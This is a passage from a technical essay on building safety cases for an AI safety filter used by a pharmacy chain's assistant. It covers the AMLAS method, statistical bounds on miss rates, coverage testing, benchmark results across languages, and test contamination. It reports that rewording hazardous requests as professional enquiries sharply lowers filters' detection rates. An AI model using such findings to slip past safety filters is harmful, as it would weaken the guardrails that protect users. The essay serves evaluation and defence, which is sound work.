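The integrity claim is about the software around the classifier. Engineers can support it with ordinary methods, such as reading the code that calls the filter, then switching the filter off in a test and checking that customers get the fixed refusal. The claim could be true even if the filter missed everything it was meant to catch, so the safety case also needs a claim about the filter's verdicts. A detect-and-respond claim allows for some misses but limits how long each one lasts.

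### AMLAS, stage by stage

When the component is a trained model, the University of York's AMLAS method supplies the argument that supports such claims. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mainly addresses classifiers that learn from labelled examples before deployment, as most filters do. The method has six stages, and each ends with a reusable argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation.

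| Stage | What the team does | Top claim of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Traces the system's hazards to the component and allocates safety requirements to it | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measurable requirements on the model and validates the translation | The model satisfies the allocated requirements |
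| 3. Data | Specifies, gathers and checks three separate datasets | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, logs the decisions and selects one | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data hidden from its developers, proves properties of it, or both | The model meets each measurable requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole system and sets up monitoring | The requirements still hold after installation and during operation |

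The first two stages of AMLAS turn a hazard into measurable requirements. Suppose the hazard is that a self-driving car hits someone at a crossing. In Stage 1, the safety engineers write a requirement without machine-learning metrics, such as that the component shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. In Stage 2, they and the model's developers make this measurable by specifying that the model shall place the pedestrian within five pixels of the true position and detect anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. AMLAS always requires both performance and robustness (good results on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data). The measures must also reflect the harm. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph, though both count as one error in an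 accuracy score.

The patterns form a single tree. The claim from Stage 1 divides into an argument about development and an argument about deployment. For the development argument, the author has to show that the measurable requirements faithfully translate the allocated ones, and that the model meets them. Stage 5 provides the evidence for the second point, from testing, formal proof or both. The arguments about data and learning are side branches that give reasons for confidence in the model and its tests. The top claim also depends on an explicit assumption that the engineers allocated the right requirements, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify.

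Two rules in AMLAS would be useful to anyone buying a filter. People who did not build the model should collect verification data designed to break the model, and the developers should never see those data. Otherwise the developers can fix the specific failures in the data without fixing the wider class that each one represents. In Stage 6, the team must also predict the model's errors, log them, and show that the rest of the system stays acceptably safe when they happen.

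### SMIRK, a worked case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, through all six stages and published the code and the full argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects an object, a neural network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike those in the training data. The team limited the conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

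The system requirement was to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. The hazard analysis therefore produced two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. The team rated both as potentially fatal, and judged ghost braking harder for the driver to counteract. It then set numerical limits, which engineers from a separate company checked on images of three human figures that the developers had not used. The main results were:

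| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's developers had chosen the detector's threshold to meet the false-positive limit on their own data. On the new images, the detector alone exceeded that limit. SMIRK met it only with the anomaly detector, which made misses about 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all the requirements.

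Their published numbers give a reviewer some grounds to disagree. The results use a 3% limit on failures in five-image sequences, but the original requirement allowed only 1%, and the system's 2.3% exceeds that. Of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly detector added, all within 50 metres, 2,546 involved a construction worker, the only adult male figure in the verification images. The training images contained men in casual and business clothes but no construction workers. Each figure accounts for about a third of the verification images, so the miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres was roughly 9%, above the 7% limit that the system met on average. The system was also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. A filter's average performance could hide a weakness on one hazard in the same way.

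Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system. It braked as soon as it could in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two, because the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with cones, spheres and other shapes. The two collisions show that the hazard can still occur when a component works as intended.

The SMIRK safety case has one large gap as a model for a filter. It followed a car-safety standard that covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attack, so it assumes that nobody is trying to fool the detector.

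### The pharmacy filter in six stages

The chain's safety team would start with the harm, such as a customer using the assistant's answer to poison someone. Without the filter, the assistant would give the ten harmful answers a day, or 70 a week. If the chain decides it can tolerate one a week (an invented figure), the filter has to stop 69 of the 70, so its miss rate can be at most 1.4%. That limit applies only to the requests the model would answer, which are a tenth of the hazardous ones, and a filter could do well on hazardous requests overall but badly on that tenth.

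In Stage 2 the team would set the 1.4% limit separately for each listed hazard, and require the filter's verdict to stay the same when a customer misspells a drug's name or puts the question inside a story. The team would also need a limit on false alarms, some of which SMIRK suggests treating as hazards themselves. For instance, a parent who asks about a toddler and paracetamol and gets a fixed refusal may lose important time.

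The next two stages are difficult for a company that buys its filter, because the vendor holds the training data and the development log. If the vendor started from somebody else's general-purpose model, even the vendor may not know what data that model was trained on. The company can ask for documents, but it will probably have to leave this part of the argument incomplete and say so in the safety case.

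The team can do much more in Stage 5. Pharmacists who had no part in choosing the threshold can write hazardous and innocent requests, keep them from the vendor, and use them to test every version the vendor supplies. For Stage 6, AMLAS suggests a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real requests and records its verdicts while an existing, stable system makes the decisions. The team would also log the errors it expects, perhaps in long conversations where each message looks innocent by itself, and decide how the assistant should respond to each error.

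### "Harmful" has no complete specification

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a learned component and the explicit requirements they manage to write down. Pedestrian detection has this gap too, but there is at least a fact about whether someone was in the road. SMIRK's simulator tracked every pedestrian's position, so it could produce the correct labels automatically.

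The text of a request to a pharmacy assistant often doesn't settle whether a filter should block it. A nurse, a crime writer and a poisoner can all ask, in exactly the same words, which common medicines are fatal in combination. Their intentions differ, but the text doesn't show this, so no classifier that sees only the text could judge all three correctly. The policy can set a rule for such a question, such as blocking it for everyone, but no policy anticipates every question, and somebody has to interpret the policy for the rest.

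Those interpreters will disagree, and their disagreements affect the measurements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical example in which the same model for reading retinal images made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct answers by adjudication instead of majority vote. For the pharmacy, suppose that labellers mark 1,000 test requests as hazardous and are wrong about 20 of them. A perfect filter would let those 20 through and fail the 1.4% limit with a miss rate of 2%, while an imperfect filter that had learned the labellers' mistakes could pass.

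The chain could narrow its claim to agreement with a named panel of pharmacists who apply a dated policy and discuss every disputed case. A reviewer can test that agreement. The claim that the panel's judgments are right is separate, and needs support from clinical experience and incident reports instead of test scores.

Completeness is also a problem. AMLAS describes a road-sign reader with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, which a program can check one by one for missing data. The pharmacy has no such list of combinations for its customers' questions. AMLAS accepts that most datasets are incomplete, and asks the team to identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the case. That explanation is reasonable when the gaps are rare weather, but much weaker when some users are looking for the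 gaps.

### Arguing for the filter or for the checks around it

One response to these difficulties is to measure the learned component more thoroughly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer a template for doing this. They use hazard analysis and fault trees to work out how reliable the component must be, and then estimate the probability that it misclassifies the next random input. The estimate divides all possible inputs into small cells:

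λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, according to the operational profile, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. If 90% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1% and the other 10% in cells with a rate of 5%, the overall rate is 0.59%. The formula weights each cell's error rate by how often users send inputs in that cell, and it uses evidence about small variations around each known example.

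The method relies on seven stated assumptions, and two of them look doubtful for text. It assumes that inputs with different correct labels lie some minimum distance apart, so that everything in a small enough cell has the same label. That is plausible for photographs, but in text, changing one word can reverse the label, as when "a safe dose" becomes "a fatal dose". For cells that contain no data, the method also treats the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the correct label. If a filter consistently missed one style of request, the cells for that style would count as correct.

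Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a better way to handle regions where a model fails badly. Their simplest experiment, which used points in a square divided into 62,500 cells, may show this weakness. They estimated an error rate of 0.49%, with an upper confidence bound barely higher, but the same classifier got 1.8% of an ordinary test set wrong.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) define assuring a system as justifying a claim that it fails no more often than some bound, such as once in a million demands. Testing alone cannot support such a claim for anything beyond everyday risks, so engineers must also understand how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a trained network, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should expect learned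 components to fail and surround them with guards. Some guards may themselves be learned, but simpler guards should check those, down to conventional software that engineers can fully assure. They compare this to how engineers already handle bought-in software of uncertain origin, a description that also fits the pharmacy's filter.

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective, and the attempt to assure the learned component itself the trustworthiness perspective. They complain that people who take the trustworthiness perspective often fail to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. A defender of that perspective could reply that a guard has to recognise a failure before it can stop it, and that recognising a harmful sentence takes a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that, similarly, it is hard to build a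 guard for a self-driving car that can see other vehicles without machine learning. They see a spectrum between the two approaches, based on how much credit a safety case takes for the learned component.

AMLAS falls partway along that spectrum, since its Stage 6 requires the surrounding system to tolerate the model's errors. SMIRK also shows that a guard has drawbacks. Its learned anomaly detector, which guarded a learned detector, removed the false positives but introduced misses.

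The choice depends mostly on the failure rate that the safety case needs. If the chain must miss no more than 1.4% of plainly worded requests, direct evidence about the filter could plausibly be enough, if the labels are good. If it needs one miss in a million, or any firm limit against determined attackers, Bloomfield and Rushby's argument seems right and the filter couldn't support the claim. The chain would then need guards that don't have to understand the text. For example, it could prevent the assistant from issuing or changing prescriptions, and suspend accounts after several flagged requests.

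### Decisions made before deployment

Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism, which applies whichever arguments a safety case relies on most. In their view, safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly argue that a finished system is safe because its developer tested it before release and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Frontier developers justify using safety cases by citing the record of such cases in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the developers leave out the methods behind that record.

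Their alternative begins before training. To reduce the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, a developer would first consider what the training data contain. Since it can't remove everything dangerous from so much text, it would train the model to refuse to help, add guardrails because that training is imperfect, and have a named risk owner accept or reject the remaining risk. The filter comes late in this sequence, and how much risk it has to reduce depends on the earlier steps. Monitoring and review continue until the developer retires the system.

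The criticism is fair to much of the work it covers, but perhaps not to all of it. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that one of the papers they criticise says its framework could extend to decisions about training, and that others briefly discuss earlier stages. OpenAI's September 2026 document on safety cases is about training. Tests at deployment also have an advantage, since an outside reviewer can repeat them without trusting the developer, whereas a record of careful decisions is easy to write and hard to check. Feakins and colleagues are aware of this danger, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They respond that a safety case should grow out of risk management during development, so that the evidence exists before anyone needs it for approval.

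The pharmacy chain cannot revisit the vendor's training decisions, but its case should record its own decisions, including why it chose this filter, who set the threshold and what they were trading off, and which changes require new tests. If a manager later raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 because customers are complaining about refusals, the test report from the launch no longer covers the filter in use.

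## What ordinary testing can establish about coverage and failure rates

A test report can show the pharmacy chain the test's coverage, meaning the kinds of request that someone has tried on the filter. It can also put an upper limit on how often the filter misses. The chain needs both, because a low miss rate over thousands of English requests is no evidence about requests in Polish, and one blocked Polish request is hardly any evidence about how often the filter misses others.

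### Covering code and neurons

Testers of conventional software usually measure structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that their tests have run. Statement coverage counts lines of code, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the assistant's code withholds an answer if the score reaches the threshold or if the filter takes more than two seconds to reply. Three tests satisfy MC/DC: one with neither condition, one with only a high score, and one with only a slow reply. If nobody had tested the slow reply, the coverage report would show the gap, but it wouldn't show whether the tested code does the right thing.

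A neural network performs nearly the same operations on every input, so a single question about opening hours can run every line of its code. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which presents a tool for testing neural networks, warns that conventional coverage methods are not straightforward to apply to them.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small unit of the network that outputs one number, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes that number above a chosen level:

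neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons)

Unlike line coverage, this measure does not reach 100% at once. A standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists several later refinements, including a version of MC/DC. One of them, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of values that each neuron produced on the training data into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach (*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022).

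These measures turned out to be a poor guide to faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. A likely reason is that a neuron, unlike a line of code, has no specification. Nobody can say what the 4,000th neuron of a filter ought to output when a customer asks about insulin, and the verdict depends on thousands of neurons together. A page of random characters might raise neuron coverage more than 500 carefully written questions about overdoses. Work on the measures continues, for instance in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), but a high coverage figure would give a reviewer of the pharmacy's case little evidence about poisoning. Structural coverage is still worth measuring for the ordinary code around the filter.

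### Covering the situations a filter meets

A more useful approach is to list the ways requests differ and check that the tests include each one. The values and counts below are invented for the pharmacy.

| Dimension | Examples | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Policy category | poisoning another person, self-harm, forged prescriptions | 12 |
| Phrasing | blunt, misspelt, inside a story, in the style of a professional enquiry | 10 |
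| Language | English, Polish, Urdu, two languages mixed | 8 |
| File type | none, photograph, PDF | 5 |
| Conversation length | one message, two to five, six to twenty, more | 4 |
| Tool call | none, stock lookup, prescription record | 3 |

Together these make 57,600 combinations. A team that cannot write that many tests can choose a smaller set in which every pair of values, such as Polish with a photograph, occurs at least once. That takes at least 120 tests here, because there are 120 pairs of policy category and phrasing. The smaller set would reliably include the conditions for a weakness that needs two of the listed features at once, but it may miss those for a weakness that needs three. It also covers only the values the team listed, so a phrasing that nobody thought of does not appear as a gap.

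The tests have to use the pharmacy's own policy categories. As *SafePyramid* (2026) notes, most filters learn a fixed list of risks, so a vendor's tests will usually cover the vendor's list. Each format needs separate tests too. *UniGuard* reports that adding written safety policies to the training of its smallest filter raised the filter's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with policies of the same kind, but barely changed its scores on two others. The paper concludes that policy text alone does not make a filter work across formats.

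Language is the dimension with the most published evidence. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filters on conversations about subjects such as health and law, based on questions that African professionals had written. Each filter had to decide whether the assistant's replies broke a policy. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of a filter's alarms that are correct) on a scale from 0 to 100.

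| Filter | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
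| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 43 points between the first column and the last, and a buyer who saw only its English score would not have known about the drop. Some of the loss may come from the machine translations, which people only partly checked. The low English scores also need careful interpretation, because several of these filters apply their own fixed categories but were scored against other policies. PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, did slightly better outside English.

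A team has to test each language it claims to cover, because English isn't always the safest. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined language models' own refusals, not separate filters, in 61 configurations and ten languages. In 22 of the configurations, it was easier to get a harmful answer in English than in languages with little training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tracks its own filter on roughly 29,000 exchanges in 17 languages because good English results "cannot certify" the others.

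Phrasing can matter even more. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on requests that break rules drawn from the AI regulations and policies of 13 jurisdictions. Each hazardous request has a plain version and one that reads like a legitimate professional or bureaucratic enquiry. The largest Qwen3Guard caught 44% of the plain requests and 4% of the reworded ones. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which also received the relevant rule with each request, fell from 94% to 72%. Some of these rules concern duties that a general-purpose filter was never meant to enforce, which would explain low scores overall but not such a steep fall between two versions of the same request. In the same paper, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.85 on one existing multilingual benchmark and 0.27 on another.

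Their results also show why recall means little without the false alarm rate. The smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 46% of the plain hazardous requests, slightly more than Qwen3Guard, but it also flagged 46% of the permitted ones, so it did no better than flagging 46% of all requests at random.

Some hazards cannot be detected from the text alone. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests of filters on advice to refugees, with policies in English and Farsi. The filters often approved replies they could not check, such as a referral to an organisation that might not exist, and their scores for the same policy differed between the two languages. The pharmacy's filter has a similar problem if the assistant can give a wrong number for the poisons helpline. More varied test requests will not solve it, because the filter would need access to the facts.

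### What a run without misses supports

Suppose the filter's true miss rate is *m*, and the team tests it on *n* hazardous requests chosen independently of each other. The chance that it blocks one of them is 1 − *m*, so the chance that it blocks them all is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If *m* is large, a clean run is unlikely. The team can therefore rule out every value of *m* that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

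upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a filter misses none of *n* hazardous requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than a few dozen. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 95% confidence, 299 hazardous requests without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, and 2,995 support one below 0.1%. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or worse, a run of 299 without a miss would happen no more than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular filter's miss rate is below 1%.

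With a single test, the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate, so one success in each of the 57,600 combinations would be almost no evidence about any one of them. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% in each combination would take about 17 million tests. Published benchmarks also have small samples in places. After Abdullahi and colleagues removed poor translations, they had 39 test conversations in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. Even if all 39 had broken the policy and a filter had caught every one, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 7.4%.

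The pharmacy's hazardous requests are also hard to find. They make up one in 10,000 of its requests, so the team would need to sample about three million requests, or three days' traffic, to get 299 hazardous ones. The team could not use the filter to find them, because the sample would then leave out the requests that the filter misses. Reading all three million at five seconds each would take a person over 4,000 hours. Most teams therefore write their own hazardous requests, which takes much less work, but they then can't be sure that the tests resemble what customers send. False alarms are far easier to measure because permitted requests are plentiful. If the filter flags 50 of 10,000 permitted requests, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 0.63%.

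### When the filter misses some of the tests

A rule that allows no misses also rejects good filters. One with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% that the team wants to show, would still miss at least one of 299 requests about a quarter of the time. The team can allow for some misses by using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the filter misses *k* of *n* requests, the upper limit is the miss rate *m* at which *k* or fewer misses would have had a 5% chance:

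Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *m*ⁱ (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* requests the filter misses. With *k* = 0 the sum has one term and reduces to the formula for a clean run. The table gives the smallest number of tests that supports a claim that the miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence.

| Misses | Tests needed | Miss rate in the test |
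|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |

The team has to fix the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding requests until it gets the result it wants, the 5% no longer holds.

The pharmacy filter's true miss rate of 1% meets the chain's limit of 1.4%, but showing this takes many test requests because the two figures are so close. The team would need roughly 2,400 hazardous requests for an even chance of getting an upper confidence limit below 1.4%, and about 5,000 for a four-in-five chance. Buying a filter with a miss rate well below the limit would cost less than testing this one enough to show that it complies.

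In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply Clopper–Pearson intervals to a narrower quantity, the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both safe and harmful replies. For one prompt and model, they saw no harmful replies at a low randomness setting and four at a higher one. Their intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% on each side, so the upper limit after *n* tests with no harmful replies is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). For 299 such tests, this gives 1.23%, compared with 1% for a one-sided 95% limit. A safety case should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

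In their main experiments, Nazeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 generated tokens for each estimate. Sampling found no harmful replies, and the upper limits on the harmful reply rate ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, which by the formula corresponds to samples of 95 down to 11 replies. They also developed a search that finds harmful replies and adds up their exact probabilities, giving a lower limit that is certain if the checker's labels are right. For one prompt and setting, the two methods together placed the true probability between one in 750,000 and one in ten. The lower limit proves that the rate is above zero, which a sample with no harmful replies cannot do. But a safety case for the pharmacy needs a rate over the prompts that customers send, and the paper leaves distributions of prompts to future work.

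In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) come closer to the pharmacy's problem. They turn a general-purpose model into a filter by giving it written instructions, and use the Clopper–Pearson limit to certify its miss rate over a dataset of attacks. Their targets were miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, at 90% confidence. In tests on fresh examples from the same datasets, every certified filter stayed within its target. At the 10% target, the simpler of their two procedures failed to certify any filter in three of four settings. The other procedure always certified one, but in one setting that filter blocked 42% of harmless inputs. These targets are far looser than the pharmacy's 1.4%, partly because small sets of examples give wide limits, however good the filter is.

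### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

To show a miss rate below one in a million using the rule of three, the pharmacy would need about three million hazardous requests without a miss. At 100 a day, that many requests would take about 82 years to arrive.

Aviation engineers have faced this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing for life-critical software. They also rejected two ways around it. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, still need too much testing. Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't solve the problem either, because the calculation relies on the versions failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini reached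 a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted the earlier paper.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it survives another *n* hours is only about even. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way would take around 115,000 years of testing. The same reasoning applies to requests. If every miss rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, then after *n* clean tests the chance of *N* more without a miss is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1). After 299 clean tests, the pharmacy would have an even chance of getting through the next 299 hazardous requests, or three days of use, without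 a miss.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at its highest integrity level, even though the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Bayesian methods can reduce testing by using what engineers knew beforehand. In the approach Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers first examine how a system was designed and built until they are, say, 95% confident that it contains no relevant faults. After *n* hours of testing without failure, they can then expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours, instead of *n*. They can also start with a modest claim for the first year, when few copies are in service, and strengthen it as experience accumulates.

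A learned filter gets little from this, because the method depends on a real possibility that the system is free of faults, and a filter with a published miss rate is known to have them. Weaker prior evidence might still help. If the pharmacy's team could justify counting its results from the previous version as 200 clean tests of the new one, it would need only about 100 more clean tests to support a 1% limit. But retraining changes a filter's behaviour everywhere, so the figure of 200 would be a judgment, and a reviewer would be right to question it first.

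For filters, testing can plausibly support miss rates down to about 1%, and perhaps 0.1% with a large and expensive test set. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively call the assurance that goes with 10⁻³ (0.1%) "weak". They warn that even this level requires that the tests are drawn at random from real use, that someone judges each result correctly, and that the future resembles the past. None of the formulas can be used to check these conditions.

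### Tests that resemble use

The limits apply to the population the tests were drawn from. To support a claim about use, the tests must be drawn from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in practice. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing that assesses reliability, which samples from this profile, from testing that looks for faults, which targets inputs where faults seem likely. A filter team needs both, but fault-finding tests don't estimate the failure rate in use.

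An invented breakdown of the pharmacy's hazardous requests shows the size of the effect.

| Type of request | Share of hazardous traffic | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 80% | 0.25% |
| English, inside a story | 15% | 3% |
| Polish | 5% | 7% |

The miss rate is 1% when weighted by traffic. A test set of plain English requests would give a rate of 0.25%, and one with equal numbers of each type would give 3.4%. The team could test each type separately and weight each result by that type's share of traffic, but it would have to estimate the shares, and the Clopper–Pearson formula would no longer apply directly to the total.

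The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses requests to defeat the filter and that the mix of requests stays the same after the test. Jawad and colleagues say that both limits apply to their certificates.

### Tests that repeat each other

Teams often enlarge a small test set by having a model paraphrase it. If the pharmacists write 30 scenarios and a model produces ten versions of each, the team will report 300 tests. In the worst case, the filter treats all ten versions of a scenario alike, so the team has effectively run 30 tests, which support a limit of 9.5% rather than 1%. If the versions agree only partly, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the set is equivalent to about 55 independent tests and the limit is about 5%. Paraphrases are useful for checking stability, but the reported number of tests should be the number of scenarios.

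Many benchmarks include several versions of the same item, so their results are not independent. Zhao and colleagues derive their reworded requests from the plain ones, and Abdullahi and colleagues translate the same conversations into several languages. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step an AI agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the steps are not independent trials either. Messages in a long conversation are dependent in the same way, so a conversation of 40 messages should count as one trial.

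### Labels from a fallible judge

Because people read slowly, teams increasingly use another language model as an automated judge to identify hazardous requests or replies. Suppose the pharmacy searches a day's traffic with a judge that marks 90% of hazardous requests and wrongly marks 0.1% of permitted ones. It will mark 90 of the 100 hazardous requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 permitted ones. The filter correctly lets nearly all of those 1,000 through, assuming that it treats them like other permitted requests, but they are counted as misses. Measured on the marked requests, the filter's miss rate appears to be about 91%, although the true rate is 1%.

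The judge can also make the opposite error and overlook hazardous requests. If it overlooks ten, and the one request that the filter missed that day is among them, the report shows no misses. This is quite likely when the judge and the filter come from the same base model, since both may classify the same wordings as harmless.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978, originally for medical screening, which in the pharmacy's terms is

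true share = (reported share − false-mark rate) / (detection rate − false-mark rate)

Suppose the filter passes 10,000 requests in a test, and 100 of them (1%) are hazardous. A judge that detects 90% of hazardous requests and wrongly flags 2% of permissible ones will flag 90 hazardous requests and 198 permissible ones, or 2.88% of the total. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives (2.88 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 0.01, which is the true rate of 1%.

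The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. If the 2% came from the judge wrongly marking four of 200 permitted requests, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. The true share could be anything from zero to about 3%. Narrowing the uncertainty to 0.2 points would take about 24,000 labelled permitted requests, which removes much of the reason for using a judge. The method works much better for quantities near the middle of the scale, such as whether a model answers 60% or 70% of questions correctly.

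*Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a related approach to pass-or-fail decisions, adjusting the pass mark for the judge's error rates and leaving the reported rate alone. Both methods need the judge to be as accurate on the test as on the labelled examples. That is doubtful for requests that got past a filter, because these are the most likely to look harmless to a model. The pharmacy should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on known misses as well as on typical hazardous requests.

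Human labels do not remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept a test item only if at least four of five language models agreed on its label, then asked people to label a sample. On average, the people agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time. With this much disagreement, a measured miss rate of 1% or 2% could easily come from errors in the labels rather than from the filter.

### Test sets that the filter has already seen

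A filter can also score well because its developers trained it on the test examples, often unintentionally. *Gate AI* (2026), a paper from the maker of a commercial filter, argues that well-known public attack collections almost certainly appear in the training data of any detector built on a modern language model. Jawad and colleagues used two of the collections it names, BIPIA and deepset, for their certificates. They kept separate examples for certification, which prevents their procedure from overfitting but doesn't help if the underlying model was already trained on the whole collection.

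*GuardNet* (2026) reports a perfect F1 score for a ProtectAI detector on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and treats the score as evidence of memorisation. Jawad and colleagues tested what appears to be the same detector on BIPIA, where it missed 88% of the attacks.

Young (2025) reports the largest gap in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which compared ten filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while one version of Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that contamination may be responsible. But many of the new prompts also presented a harmful request as research or business, and the earlier results on rewording suggest that this alone could cause a large fall. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts written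 in the same style as the public ones. Under either explanation, a buyer could not have relied on the public scores to predict performance on new requests.

Even a private test set provides weaker evidence if it is reused to choose a filter. Suppose the pharmacy's team tries 20 combinations of instructions and threshold on the same 299 hazardous requests and keeps one that misses none. If each combination had a true miss rate of 1%, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%, compared with 5% for a single combination. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the 20 attempts, which raises the number of hazardous requests that must be tested without a miss from 299 to 597. Jawad and colleagues use this correction in their simpler procedure.

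Their other procedure lets a program keep improving the instructions in response to test results. Each check reveals very little about the private requests, often only that a candidate's limit on the training data held up, and each failed check uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the search stops and the team has to collect new requests. A team that tunes by hand could follow the same discipline by recording every time anyone, including the vendor, looks at the results.

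## What red teaming shows about determined attackers

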